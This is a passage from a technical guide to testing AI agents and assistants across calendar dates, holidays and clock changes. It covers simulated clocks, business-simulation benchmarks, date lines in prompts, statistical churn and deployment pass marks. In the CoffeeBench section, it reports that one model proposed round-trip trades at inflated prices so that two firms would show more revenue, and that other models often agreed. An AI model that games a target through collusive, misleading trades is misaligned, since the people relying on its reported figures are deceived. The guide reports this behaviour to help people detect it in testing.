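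The researchers also checked whether the simulated clock changed the results. They ran 50 scenarios from GAIA-2, a benchmark in which messages can arrive while the agent is working, on the original software and on SCLATE, seven times each. The pass rates overlapped, and a run on one system disagreed with a run on the other about as often as two runs on the same system did. Any team that builds a shifted clock could copy this check. Time still passes while the model writes, so a slow model may finish after midnight when a fast one finishes before it.

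SCLATE was designed to compare agents' memory systems. All 100 of its MetaClaw runs cover the same period, which is 16 March to 24 April 2026 according to the dates in the paper. That period starts eight days after the American clock change, but it includes the end of a quarter, Easter and the American tax deadline.

A drop in the score on one of those dates would prove little, because the tasks get harder as the weeks pass. One small model running in Claude Code without memory got 37.4% right on days 1 to 20 and 9.2% on days 21 to 30. A tester would have to give the agent the same tasks on another date to learn whether 15 April itself affected the score. Moving the whole scenario to include a clock change could also be a useful test, since one of the memory systems runs a job at 02:00 every night.

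### Three boundary cases

The two New York cases below depend on American law staying as it is. If Congress makes daylight saving time permanent, 01:30 will occur only once on 7 November.

| Case | Correct outcome | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly job at 02:30, New York, 14 March 2027 | One run, at 03:30 local time (07:30 universal time) | Run the clock from 01:55 to 04:00 and count the runs for 14 March: exactly one |
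| Nightly job at 01:30, New York, 7 November 2027 | One run, at the first 01:30 (05:30 universal time) | Run the clock through both hours, restart the scheduler between them, and count the runs: exactly one |
| One-year membership renewed on 29 February 2028 | Last day of cover is 28 February 2029, unless the contract gives another | Log in at 23:59 on 28 February 2029, then at 00:01 on 1 March: one renewal charge and no gap in cover |

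On 14 March, New York's clocks go from 01:59 to 03:00, so 02:30 never happens. The outcome in the table follows iCalendar, the common standard for exchanging calendar entries, which applies the offset from before the jump and so gives 03:30. Some schedulers run the job at 03:00 instead, which is usually harmless. Skipping the job is worse if it sends the day's orders to the warehouse. If a person asks an agent for a reminder at 02:30 that night, the agent should mention that the time doesn't exist.

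On 7 November, 01:30 local time occurs twice, at 05:30 and 06:30 universal time. iCalendar uses the first occurrence. The check includes a restart because a scheduler that keeps its record of past runs only in memory may lose it and run the job again.

The test should also include an hourly job, which should run 25 times on 7 November and 23 times on 14 March. A careless fix that blocks every repeated local time would stop one of the 25 November runs.

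The job can go wrong the following night even if the clock change went well. Suppose it collects orders from "the last 24 hours". On 8 November it runs 25 hours after the previous run, so it misses an hour of orders. On 15 March it runs after only 23 hours and collects an hour of orders twice. To catch both faults, a tester can place a test order every ten minutes throughout the weekend and check that each one reaches the warehouse exactly once.

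The membership outcome in the table gives the customer 366 days, the same as someone who renewed on 28 February 2028. Microsoft's leap-year fix returns 28 February 2029, which is therefore correct if that is the last day of cover, but a day short if the program ends the membership at the start of that day.

Two programs in one shop may disagree about which date falls one year after 29 February. An automatic test can check for this by renewing a membership on the website and then comparing the end date in the database, the confirmation email and the assistant's answer to "when does my membership end?"

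Running the clock on to 2032 is worthwhile because it shows how a program calculates renewal dates. A program that counts every renewal from the original purchase will return to 29 February, but one that adds a year to the previous renewal will stay on 28 February. Either date may be acceptable, but the website and the billing system need to use the same one.

### Benchmarks that stay on one date

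Builders of agent benchmarks have a good reason to fix the date, because the correct answer to a task that includes the words "next Friday" would otherwise change every week. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, tell the agent that it is 3 p.m. Eastern Standard Time on 15 May 2024. That was a Wednesday, and New York was on daylight time, so the "Standard" label is slightly wrong.

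An agent can do well on such tasks without facing a weekend, a month-end or a clock change. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. A customer in New York books at 4 p.m. on Saturday 13 March 2027 and asks to cancel at 4.30 p.m. on Sunday. The agent should agree, because the clocks went forward overnight and only 23 and a half hours have passed, but subtracting the two local times gives 24 and a half.

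To move a benchmark to a different date, the tester has to shift the date in the instructions and the dates of all the flights and bookings in the database by the same number of days. If only the instructions change, the flights and bookings keep their old dates. A shift of 364 days is a good control because it keeps the weekdays the same.

In some benchmarks, time passes during the task. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can watch an inbox, a share price or a calendar and act when something happens. Each of its 100 tasks plays scripted events over ten minutes by default, which is too short to cover a season but long enough to include midnight or a clock change. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, agents that checked the page at fixed intervals cost about ten times as much as agents with a tool that waited for the page to change.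 A clock that skips idle time would avoid much of that expense in longer tests.

Public holidays also change who is available to help. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) proposes WaitBench, a benchmark with a simulated clock and a simulated person. It is still a design. If someone builds it, a tester could have the simulated person leave at noon on 24 December and see what the agent tells customers waiting for an answer.

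### A simulated year in an online shop

A few benchmarks simulate a business for months. In the most detailed, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, give an agent 100,000 yuan and the calendar year 2026 to run up to four stores on a Chinese online marketplace. The agent researches products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and ships orders. The simulation calculates each product's daily demand by multiplying seven numbers:

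demand = β × φ × w × m × σ × ε × ρ

Here β is the usual demand for that category of product, φ the effect of the price and ρ the store's reputation. The other four come from the calendar: w is 1.3 at weekends and 1 on other days, m is the effect of a promotion, σ depends on the month, and ε on events such as storms. The program then reduces the result if the category or the whole store is near its capacity, and a store can't sell more than it has in stock.

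A promotion counts only if the agent joins it and chooses a discount:

m = 1 + (M − 1) × min(1, discount ÷ 0.30)

For the Midyear Mega Sale, M is 3. A 15% discount doubles demand and a 30% discount triples it, before the effect of the lower price. A larger discount doesn't increase m further.

The calendar has eight promotions and ten market events, including these:

| Entry | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
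|---|---|---|
| Winter Storm | 15–18 January | Food demand ×2, sports ×0.2; deliveries from suppliers take 2.5 times as long |
| Logistics Hub Shutdown | 20–24 May | Deliveries from suppliers take five times as long |
| Midyear Mega Sale | 29–31 May and 14–18 June | Demand up to ×3 |
| Summer Heatwave | 5–11 July | Appliances ×3, sports ×0.3 |
| Grand Autumn Carnival | 15–16 October, 20–21 October, 31 October–14 November | Demand up to ×3.5 |

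The agent normally gets about a week's notice of a promotion, but gets news of a storm or heatwave only on the day it begins. The market events are therefore surprises, so only the promotions, months and weekends test preparation for known dates. None of the 18 entries is a public holiday.

In a badly overstocked shop, the capacity limits can also hide the calendar's effect on sales. For one product on a promotion Saturday, they cut expected sales from 128 units to 9, and the limit on its category alone divided demand by 7.5. At that level of demand, doubling demand for the whole category would raise its sales by only about 7%, before the store-wide limit reduced them further.

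Fan and colleagues ran 18 models through the year five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 1,431,425 yuan on average and Qwen3.5-Plus with about 1,100. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Nine of the 18 models used the price-setting tool fewer than three times a year on average. Fan and colleagues note that these models left their listed prices unchanged while season, promotions and reputation changed demand.

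In the formula, a heatwave multiplies demand by the same number at every price, so it doesn't change the most profitable price, provided the shop has enough stock and is well below its capacity. For example, if an item costs the shop 60% of its reference price and each one-point price rise cuts demand by three points, the best price, ignoring fees and returns, is about 97% of the reference price with or without the heatwave.

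Promotions are different because they also make customers more sensitive to price. During the Midyear Mega Sale this sensitivity doubles, and the best price for the same item falls to 88% of the reference price. The agent needs to offer a 30% discount to get the full increase in demand, so it should first raise the listed price to 126% of the reference price. This is the best strategy under the formula, though real shoppers might resent it. A model that sets prices twice a year can't do this for eight promotions, so its inactivity probably cost it some money during them.

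### What the final balance can't show

The main score is the money left on 31 December, which depends on everything the agent did all year. GPT-5.6 Sol came first even though 18% of its spending on stock went to fraudulent suppliers. An agent could also prepare poorly for promotions and still finish with a good balance.

Fan and colleagues report that models which joined more promotions ended with more money, and conclude that neglecting events explains none of the failures. That conclusion doesn't follow, because we would expect the same pattern if neglecting promotions cost money. We would also expect it if successful models had more stores and stock to enter, so the pattern doesn't show whether neglect contributed to the failures.

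Every run also starts on 1 January. By November an agent has been trading for ten months and may have lost much of its early history, because the software deletes old messages when the model's working space fills up. Weak results in November could be due to the season or to how long the agent has been running.

Running the same simulation with a different calendar would separate these causes:

| Version of the year | What the tester changes | What it would reveal |
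|---|---|---|
| No events | Removes all 18 promotions and events | How much the agent gained or lost through them |
| Moved events | Moves each entry by one or two whole weeks, within the same month where possible | Whether the agent follows the announcements or remembered dates |
| July start | Runs from 1 July to 30 June with the same yearly pattern | Whether a weak month is due to the date or to the length of the run |

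Any seller would earn less in a year without the promotions, so the tester also needs to run a simple program on both versions of the year for comparison. The program might join every promotion at a 30% discount and order extra stock on the day of the announcement. If removing the promotions costs this program 100,000 yuan and the agent only 40,000, the agent was making poor use of them.

Five runs of each version would rarely be enough. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 498,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 231,000. With that much variation, the difference between two five-run averages would be uncertain by roughly 340,000 yuan in either direction. Reducing that to 50,000 yuan would take more than 160 runs of each version. Scoring the event windows separately would take fewer runs, measuring stock on the first day, sales lost to empty shelves and profit during the promotion.

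The tester should also confirm that each simulated event does what its announcement describes. The Raw Material Shortage in November includes a cost increase that the program never uses, so suppliers' prices stay the same. An agent that rushed to buy before prices rose would tie up its money without saving any.

### Festivals and month-ends in other simulations

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates 90 days of trade between two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Demand varies by day of the week and rises during a festival. The agents know the festival's dates but not its size. One of the baselines is the kind of simple program this comparison needs, a rule-based roaster that stocks up for the festival. Three of the eight models earned less than this roaster, but its profit varied so much over three runs that the ranking is uncertain.

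Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which an agent runs a vending machine, also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather. Its sequel, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a year. Language models write the suppliers' replies in both tests, and Fan and colleagues criticise this because the replies vary from run to run. This variation would add more noise to a comparison between two calendars.

AccountingBench, from the software company Penrose, tests models on month-end accounting by having them close a company's books month after month. Each month starts from the last one's balances, so an error in March can still distort the figures in December. A tester who wanted to find out whether December is harder in itself would have to start that month from correct books.

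Deadlines can change an agent's behaviour as well as its workload. When Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both would report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. A company that gives an agent a quarterly target should therefore simulate the last week of the quarter both with and without the target, and read the trades.

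### Real and invented event names

Fan and colleagues gave their promotions invented names, because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory instead of from evidence. But their simulation still shows the real dates, so a model may recognise the festivals anyway. The last part of the Grand Autumn Carnival includes 11 November, which is Singles' Day, and the Midyear Mega Sale ends on 18 June, the date of another well-known Chinese sale.

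To separate memory from inference, a tester has to vary both:

| | Usual dates | Moved dates |
|---|---|---|
| Real name | Closest to real use, where memory can help | Does the agent follow the announcement when it contradicts memory? |
| Invented name | The date may still give the event away | Can the agent work out what to do from announcements and sales? |

A deployed system should be free to use what it remembers. A shop's agent ought to know what Black Friday is, so the main test should use real holiday names and the coming year's dates. Lunar New Year, for example, falls earlier in 2027 than in 2026, so an agent that relies on the 2026 date will have its stock ready after the 2027 holiday has begun.

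The invented names show how an agent will cope with events its training data never described. If it prepares well for Black Friday but badly for an invented sale of the same size, it will probably also prepare badly for the shop's own anniversary sale.

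## Changing the date in a language model's prompt

The date that a language model receives is usually one line of text in the system prompt, so a tester can change it in a few seconds without shifting a clock. It is harder to distinguish the effect of a holiday from the changes that any new date causes.

### Where the date comes from

The date can come from the model's chat template or, with a hosted model, from the provider's servers, and it isn't always obvious which. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, to ask Qwen3 for the date with an empty system prompt and no internet access. Qwen3 correctly answered 10 July 2026. Its standard template contains no date, so the provider must have added one.

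Any tester can run the same check. A model can't reliably give a date after its training ended unless the prompt supplies it.

Templates handle dates differently, which can spoil a test. *The Date You Didn't Set* covers six models. Five of their templates take the date from the computer's clock, but Llama 3.1's inserts 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date. Granite's and Mistral's include a date only when the developer has written no system message, so adding even a one-sentence system message removes it. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, tested Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024, but its saved prompts contain the template's fallback date, 26 July. Before comparing dates, the tester should print and read the complete prompt.

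### The paired date test

A paired date test gives a model the same items under different dates, with all other settings unchanged. It compares the model's answers to each item across dates, so a batch of unusually hard questions can't make one date look worse than another.

1. Choose a reference date, several control dates and the event dates.
2. Write down the correct answer to every item on every date.
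3. Fix the model version, the settings, and the order and grouping of the items.
4. Run the reference date twice.
5. Run the other dates, changing only the date line.
6. For each date, count the losses (items that were right on the reference date and are now wrong) and the gains (the reverse).

If the two runs in step 4 differ, something other than the date is changing the answers. In both 2026 studies of prompt dates, repeating a date on the researchers' own machines produced identical outputs. Hosted models are often less consistent, so the tester should run every date several times on them and treat the differences between runs of the same date as the minimum to expect between different dates.

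Step 2 matters because the date should affect some answers and not others. Here are two items of each kind for the invented toy and kitchenware shop:

| Should the date matter? | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | "A box holds 12 mugs. How many boxes do I need for 150 mugs?" | 13, on every date |
| No | Sort this message: "The mixer arrived with a cracked bowl." | Damaged goods, on every date |
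| Yes | "I have 14 days from today to pay. What is the last day?" | On 8 November 2027: Monday 22 November. On 13 December 2027: Wednesday 29 December |
| Yes | "This mixer was a gift, bought on 10 December 2027. Can I still return it?" | On 31 January 2028: yes. On 1 February 2028: no |

The payment item assumes terms that move a deadline from an English weekend or bank holiday to the next working day. Fourteen days after 13 December is Monday the 27th, the first of that year's two substitute holidays. A new tax year can be tested in the same way. A British tax assistant should give the current tax year as 2026–27 on 5 April 2027 and as 2027–28 the next day.

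Changing a correct answer is an error on the first two items but required on the last two, so the two kinds need separate scores. It also helps to count a date-dependent item as correct only if the model gets both dates right. Otherwise an assistant that accepts returns on any date gets half marks.

The tester should put the payment terms and the returns policy in the prompt, so that a wrong answer can't come from the outdated copy of the policy that caused trouble in December.

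### How many answers change between two dates

Churn is the share of test items that switch between right and wrong from one run to another. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports churn for six models when the date in the prompt changes from one plausible date to another. Plausible dates are those from 2024 to 2026 that a real evaluation of the models might contain. The researchers gave each model 96 items from each of four standard tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and programming. They ran every item under nine dates and compared all 36 pairs.

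The median churn was 6.6%. It was 4.3% between consecutive days, about the same as from changing only the batch size (the number of items the computer processes together). Averaged over the four tests, churn ranged from 2.7% for Mistral to 15.9% for SmolLM3.

One test question was to solve x² + 1 = 0 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With 10 February 2025 in the prompt, Llama 3.2 calculated 1² + 1 as 2 and found no solution. With 12 February, it calculated the sum as 0 and correctly answered x = 1.

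Accuracy changed much less than the individual answers did, by a median of 2.3 percentage points, because gains cancelled most of the losses. If each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the typical difference in accuracy between two dates is:

standard deviation = √(churn ÷ number of items)

With 6.6% churn on 96 items, random changes would give a standard deviation of 2.6 points, or an average change of about 2.1 points up or down. The observed average of 2.3 is close to that, so most of these dates seem to shift scores at random rather than make the model better or worse.

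On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tended to give a lower probability to their chosen answer when that answer changed with the date. For the smaller Llama 3.1, this probability averaged 84% when the answer stayed the same on every date and 42% when it did not. Where a system provides these probabilities, a tester can use them to find questions whose answers are likely to change, without running many dates. This doesn't work for every model, since the smallest Gemma model gave an average of 89% even to answers that changed.

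Few evaluations of language models control for the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* examined 11 widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. It also reviewed 16 conference papers that had run models whose templates insert the current date. None of the papers gave the date, though 13 named the type of graphics processor.

### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried a whole year of dates, from 1 January to 31 December 2024, on nine models. They checked that none of the questions depended on the date. The gaps between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points, were:

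| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (three tests) | 2.52 | 6.06 |
| School mathematics | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| Programming | 4.81 | 7.32 |

A 14-point gap may be less alarming than it sounds, because a range over a year of dates depends heavily on the number of questions. The paper lists 1,319 questions for the mathematics test, but eight of the nine mathematics gaps are whole multiples of 1/132. This would be very unlikely with 1,319 questions and is what a one-tenth sample would produce. Similarly, most of the gaps on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, are multiples of 1/285. The researchers probably used subsets of both tests.

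If churn is 6.6% and the dates are otherwise unrelated, the expected gap between the best and worst of 366 dates is about 5.9 times the standard deviation of a single date's score. That standard deviation is √(churn ÷ twice the number of questions), so the expected gap is about 3 points with 1,319 questions and about 9 with 132. The average mathematics gap of 7.75 points is therefore no larger than ordinary churn would produce on a 132-question test. On a test that small, churn of 16%, about SmolLM3's average, would account for the 14-point gap.

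The small sample explains only part of the mathematics gap. Cutting the MMLU set to 132 questions would widen its average gap from 2.3 points to roughly 3.4, still less than half the mathematics gap. Longer answers also seem to be more sensitive to the date. When the researchers asked the smaller Llama 3.1 to reason step by step on MMLU, its score varied more from date to date than when it answered directly. An early change in wording can alter the reasoning that follows. Giving the models five worked examples reduced the average multiple-choice gap only slightly, from 2.52 points to 2.27.

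No date consistently gave better scores. For two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The correlation between accuracy and how late in the year the date fell had a median of 0.02 across 27 combinations of model and test. One combination reached 0.53, so a particular model could still have a seasonal drift.

The paper reports 365 runs for each model and test, but 2024 had 366 days. Anyone using its data to study leap days should first check that it includes 29 February.

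The date is also just one of many details that affect a model's scores. On MMLU, the smaller Llama 3.1's scores varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt as across the year of dates, and almost as much when the researchers shuffled the answer options. Changing the batch size had a slightly smaller effect.

### When a holiday looks bad

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 500 messages whose correct category doesn't depend on the date. With 6.6% churn, changing the prompt from any one date to another will change the assistant's chosen category for about 33 of them.

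The tester uses 9 November 2027 as the reference date and then changes the date in the prompt to 25 December. The assistant now missorts 24 messages that it had sorted correctly, and correctly sorts 12 that it had missorted. These 36 flips leave 12 fewer messages sorted correctly, so accuracy falls by 2.4 points.

McNemar's test is the usual way to judge such a result. It sets aside the 464 messages that didn't flip and treats each flip as the toss of a coin, with losses as heads and gains as tails. If the two dates were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would occur with this probability:

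p = 2 × (chance of 12 or fewer tails in 36 tosses) = 2 × 0.0326 = 0.065

This is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With an ordinary date, a loss at least this lopsided would occur about one time in 30.

A smaller p-value wouldn't be enough to show that Christmas is the cause either. With 26 losses and 10 gains, p is 0.011, which is good evidence that the assistant does worse with "25 December" in its prompt than with "9 November". But the assistant may have done unusually well with 9 November. Suppose five control dates, compared with the same reference, show net losses of 1, 4, 6, 9 and 13 messages. Then the assistant probably did better than usual with the reference date, and a net loss of 12 at Christmas is within the range for ordinary dates.

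Using more control dates makes Christmas less likely to come last by chance. With 19 of them, that chance would be one in 20 if Christmas were an ordinary date. A team that tests ten holidays this way would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the results were independent.

The control dates determine which effects the test can separate. Other days in December help separate the effect of Christmas from that of the month, and the 25th of other months controls for the day number. If the template prints the weekday, the controls should include dates that fall on the same weekday. Testing Christmas Day in 2026, 2027 and 2028 is also worthwhile. If the model does worse on all three than on nearly all the controls, the team has reason to examine the individual errors. If it does worse only on the 2027 date, the cause is more likely to be that particular string of characters.

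Even if changing the date has a real effect, that effect comes only from the words "25 December". It doesn't show how the assistant will handle the messages customers send at Christmas. Estimating that requires the backtests and reweighting described earlier.

### Did ChatGPT slow down in December?

At the end of 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was giving short or incomplete answers. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. This is the best-known claim that a language model's behavior changes with the season.

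Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this "winter break hypothesis" on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch wrote two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and sent the same programming task 477 times with each. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5% (p < 0.00000023).

Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports that someone else repeated the test with 80 answers for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089. The account is second-hand, and the failed repetition is weaker evidence against Lynch than it sounds. Lynch's figures imply that individual answers varied by about 630 characters. With that much variation, a test with 80 answers per month had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a difference of 212 characters.

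Lynch's result therefore probably does show that these two prompts produced answers of different lengths, but it doesn't show that December was the reason. Lynch compared two prompts on one task, with no control dates, so the 954 answers measure the difference between those prompts precisely but can't show how much answers would have differed between two other months.

The 2026 studies suggest that almost any two dates would have produced some difference. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, changing from one plausible date to another altered the text of 38% to 81% of answers, depending on the model. Individual answers became longer or shorter by 5% to 27% on average. These changes would partly cancel over many different tasks, but Lynch used only one.

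Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models weren't consistently more accurate in any part of 2024, which also counts against a general winter slump. This evidence is indirect because they measured accuracy, not length or effort, and didn't test GPT-4 Turbo. Some models do respond more to certain months. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports that January dates changed Llama 3.2's output about five times as much as its median date did, whereas the year mattered more for Mistral.

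Another, simpler explanation for the complaints was that OpenAI had changed the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had already compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between them, with no holiday involved. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that ChatGPT should be much less lazy, but still listed both the winter explanation and an unexplained glitch as possibilities.

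A better test of the claim would use perhaps 50 programming tasks and three dates from each month. Even if December's answers were the shortest, the result could be chance, since any given month would have a one-in-twelve chance of having the shortest answers if the date had no effect. A winter break would be a good explanation only if several models showed the same result.

### Hours, weekdays and unannounced updates

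More than the date line changes when a team runs a test on a real holiday. A hosted model runs on shared computers, and the provider may handle requests differently when those computers are busy.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for daily and weekly patterns in the performance of a fixed version of GPT-4o. Every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent it the same physics question ten times. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1, averaged each group of ten, and applied Fourier analysis to the averages, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves.

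Six waves were statistically significant. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and could move the score by up to 0.14. The researchers suggest that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by switching to a compressed version of the model, and that this lowers the quality of the answers.

The waves only partly match that explanation. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours, on either side of 24. The researchers found waves of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and no peak at 24 hours. They attribute the mismatch to the method's limited resolution.

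Chance could explain most of this. The analysis checked about 88 frequencies and set a separate 5% threshold for each, so about four should exceed their thresholds even if the model had no rhythm. Each of the six waves accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variance, so four chance waves of that size would together account for at least 12%.

The total variance also leaves almost no room for real changes over time. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26² ÷ 10, or 0.0068, even if the model never changed. The published figures for the six waves add up to 0.0014, which is 20.3% of the total variance, so the total is 0.0069, almost the same. A weak rhythm is still possible, but one question about batteries and light bulbs is little evidence for it. Repeating the study with 50 questions, and with a copy of a model on a private computer for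 comparison, would be more informative.

There is stronger evidence that unannounced updates change a chatbot's answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Three changes to the services shifted the answers. On 27 September, after a redesign that users saw mainly as a renamed menu option, Mistral's chatbot began writing comments three to four times as long and reporting less confidence.

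Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral judgments on five days between 15 and 21 September, then went back to normal. Vasilyev could not find the cause. Yom Kippur fell on the 21st, so a team testing the chatbot on Jewish holidays that month could easily have mistaken this unrelated change for an effect of the holiday.

A paired date test avoids most of these problems if the tester sends each item with both dates, one straight after the other in random order, so that both dates are tested under the same conditions. If all the November items run in the morning and all the December items in the afternoon, a difference in results could come from the hour rather than the date. The tester should also repeat the reference date at the end. If its results have changed since the beginning by more than their usual run-to-run variation, the provider may have updated the model during the test.

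### Questions that need a calendar

Date-dependent items test whether a model can combine the date in the prompt with rules about weekdays, holidays or time zones. Recent benchmarks show where models fail at this.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark on the rules that govern everyday clock time. It covers skipped and repeated hours, working days, the date line and places such as Kathmandu, which is five hours and 45 minutes ahead of universal time. It includes 500 realistic items that GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. GPT-5-nano got 73.2% of these right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8%. Four small downloadable models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%.

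Some of those failures were only formatting errors. When the researchers restated the required format and the time rules, Phi-4's score rose from 28.0% to 45.0%. On a separate set of computer-generated items, the same change lowered its score from 40.8% to 35.8%, even though it formatted more answers correctly. A tester should therefore count badly formatted answers and wrong dates separately. An answer of "3 am" instead of a full timestamp may be fine for a customer but could break a program.

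Training on similar examples helped less than it first appeared to. After training on about 60,000 generated items, three models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new items from the same generator, but only 36.6% to 45.2% on the realistic ones. A mismatch in the answer key may account for part of this drop, though at most five of the 36 to 47 percentage points. The correct answers to the 25 realistic questions about week numbers are dates, whereas those to the generated ones are week labels, so a model that answers as it was trained to will fail the realistic ones.

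All of these models are small or cheap, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better. The benchmark also leaves out holidays whose dates change from year to year.

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) fills part of that gap. The benchmark asks for dates and festivals in six calendars, including the Chinese lunar, Islamic and Hebrew ones. Each question states today's date, and a program can generate new questions and answers for any date the tester chooses. A team could use the program to create a set of questions for each week before Lunar New Year or Ramadan.

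Miao and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models averaged 34.5% and did worse on future dates. An agent that wrote a short program and looked dates up in a conversion table averaged 95.31%. The models are old now, but the large difference supports giving a model a tool for this work.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes simple tools of this kind that add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the day of the week. Its sample items are useful for a first check. There are 14 days from 25 February to 10 March 2024, counting the leap day, and 15 August 2027 is a Sunday.

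If a deployed assistant has these tools, the test record should show whether it used them. An assistant that gets 29 December right by guessing may get the next deadline wrong. The tester should also check which date the assistant gave the tool, since a correct calculation from the wrong starting date still produces a wrong deadline.

### One date or many

Both 2026 studies of prompt dates recommend controlling the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing it from the template where possible, and otherwise using a fixed date and reporting it. Scores without a date fell within the range they had found over the year, so removing it did not hurt performance on those tests. *The Date You Didn't Set* recommends using a fixed date, recording it with every result and publishing it.

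This is good advice for anyone who wants to repeat a result exactly. But the shop can't remove the date from its assistant's prompt, because the assistant needs it to answer questions about returns. The live assistant will also receive a new date every morning, and a score from one fixed date may be slightly higher or lower than its average across dates.

Changing the date in the prompt by one day can change which model scores higher. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next came first with 26 June 2024 in the prompt and the larger GPT-OSS model came first with 27 June. A team that always uses 26 June will get the same winner every time, but it can't conclude from this that the winner is the better model.

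The best choice depends on the purpose of the test:

| Purpose | Date in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier result | The original date, if anyone recorded it |
| Checking that a software change has broken nothing | One fixed date, the same before and after |
| Choosing between two models | The same set of ordinary dates for both |
| Estimating everyday accuracy | Many ordinary dates |
| Looking for a holiday effect | The holiday in several years, plus control dates |

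Running every item on many dates often brings little benefit. With 500 items and 6.6% churn, the score on one date is typically about 0.8 points from the average over all dates. Averaging over nine dates would reduce this to about 0.3 points but require nine times as many runs. The choice of items matters more. At 90% accuracy, a sample of 500 items has a standard error of 1.3 points, and adding dates hardly reduces it.

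To estimate everyday accuracy, the tester can give each of the 500 items its own randomly chosen ordinary date, save the list and reuse it in later runs. One run then covers hundreds of dates, and anyone with the list can repeat it. If an item's correct answer depends on the date, the answer key must match the date assigned to that item. The tester should draw a new list each year, because a system running in 2029 will no longer receive dates from 2027.

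## Setting pass marks and watching the live date

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the system may run on the day. That decision is easier to trust if the team wrote down its pass marks before seeing any results, because people who have already planned time off tend to find almost any score acceptable.

### Two limits and a list of faults

The team needs a limit for the event window itself and can work it out from a budget. The toy and kitchenware shop expects 16,000 conversations between 24 and 27 December 2027, and each mistake costs about $25. If the manager will accept $40,000 in losses, the assistant can get 1,600 conversations wrong, or 10%, so it has to get at least 90% right.

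Another limit sets how much worse the assistant may perform during the event than on ordinary days. Suppose the staff on the holiday rota can correct 160 more mistakes a day than the assistant's usual error rate would produce. That is 4% of the day's 4,000 conversations, so accuracy may fall at most four percentage points below its level on the control dates.

A system can meet one limit and break the other. An assistant that drops from 97% to 91% is still above 90%, but it makes three times as many mistakes as usual, probably for a reason somebody could find and fix. One that drops from 89% to 88% at Christmas has barely changed, but it is below 90% even on ordinary days. For very accurate systems, the ratio of error rates is a better measure than the difference in accuracy. A fraud model that slips from 99.9% to 99.6% loses only 0.3 points but makes four times as many errors.

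A small sample may not show whether the assistant meets the pass mark. If the assistant gets 92% of 1,000 Christmas messages right, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 90.5%, so the assistant passes. With only 200 messages, the same score gives a lower end of about 88%, and the team needs more messages before it can decide.

tianpan.co suggests similar limits for changes to a prompt or model. Normally a change may lower the overall score by up to 2% and the score for any one type of message by up to 5%. If the test set is more than eight weeks old, or no longer resembles live traffic, the limits tighten to 1% overall and no fall at all for any type. A stricter limit for an old test set is sensible, but zero is too strict. With 15 types of message, 50 examples of each and churn of 6.6%, a harmless change would lower the score for any given type about 38% of the time.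 It would get through all 15 less than once in 1,000 attempts.

Some faults should fail the system whatever its average. These mostly affect every customer in the same position, but there may be too few such customers to move a percentage. The shop's assistant fails if it:

- charges, refunds or ships an order twice, or loses one, when an hour repeats or disappears
- gives a customer a date that doesn't exist
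- applies a returns policy that has expired
- promises a reply from a colleague while nobody is on duty

### What 60 clean runs prove

Suppose the tester runs 60 different conversations and none of them produces a fault on that list. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

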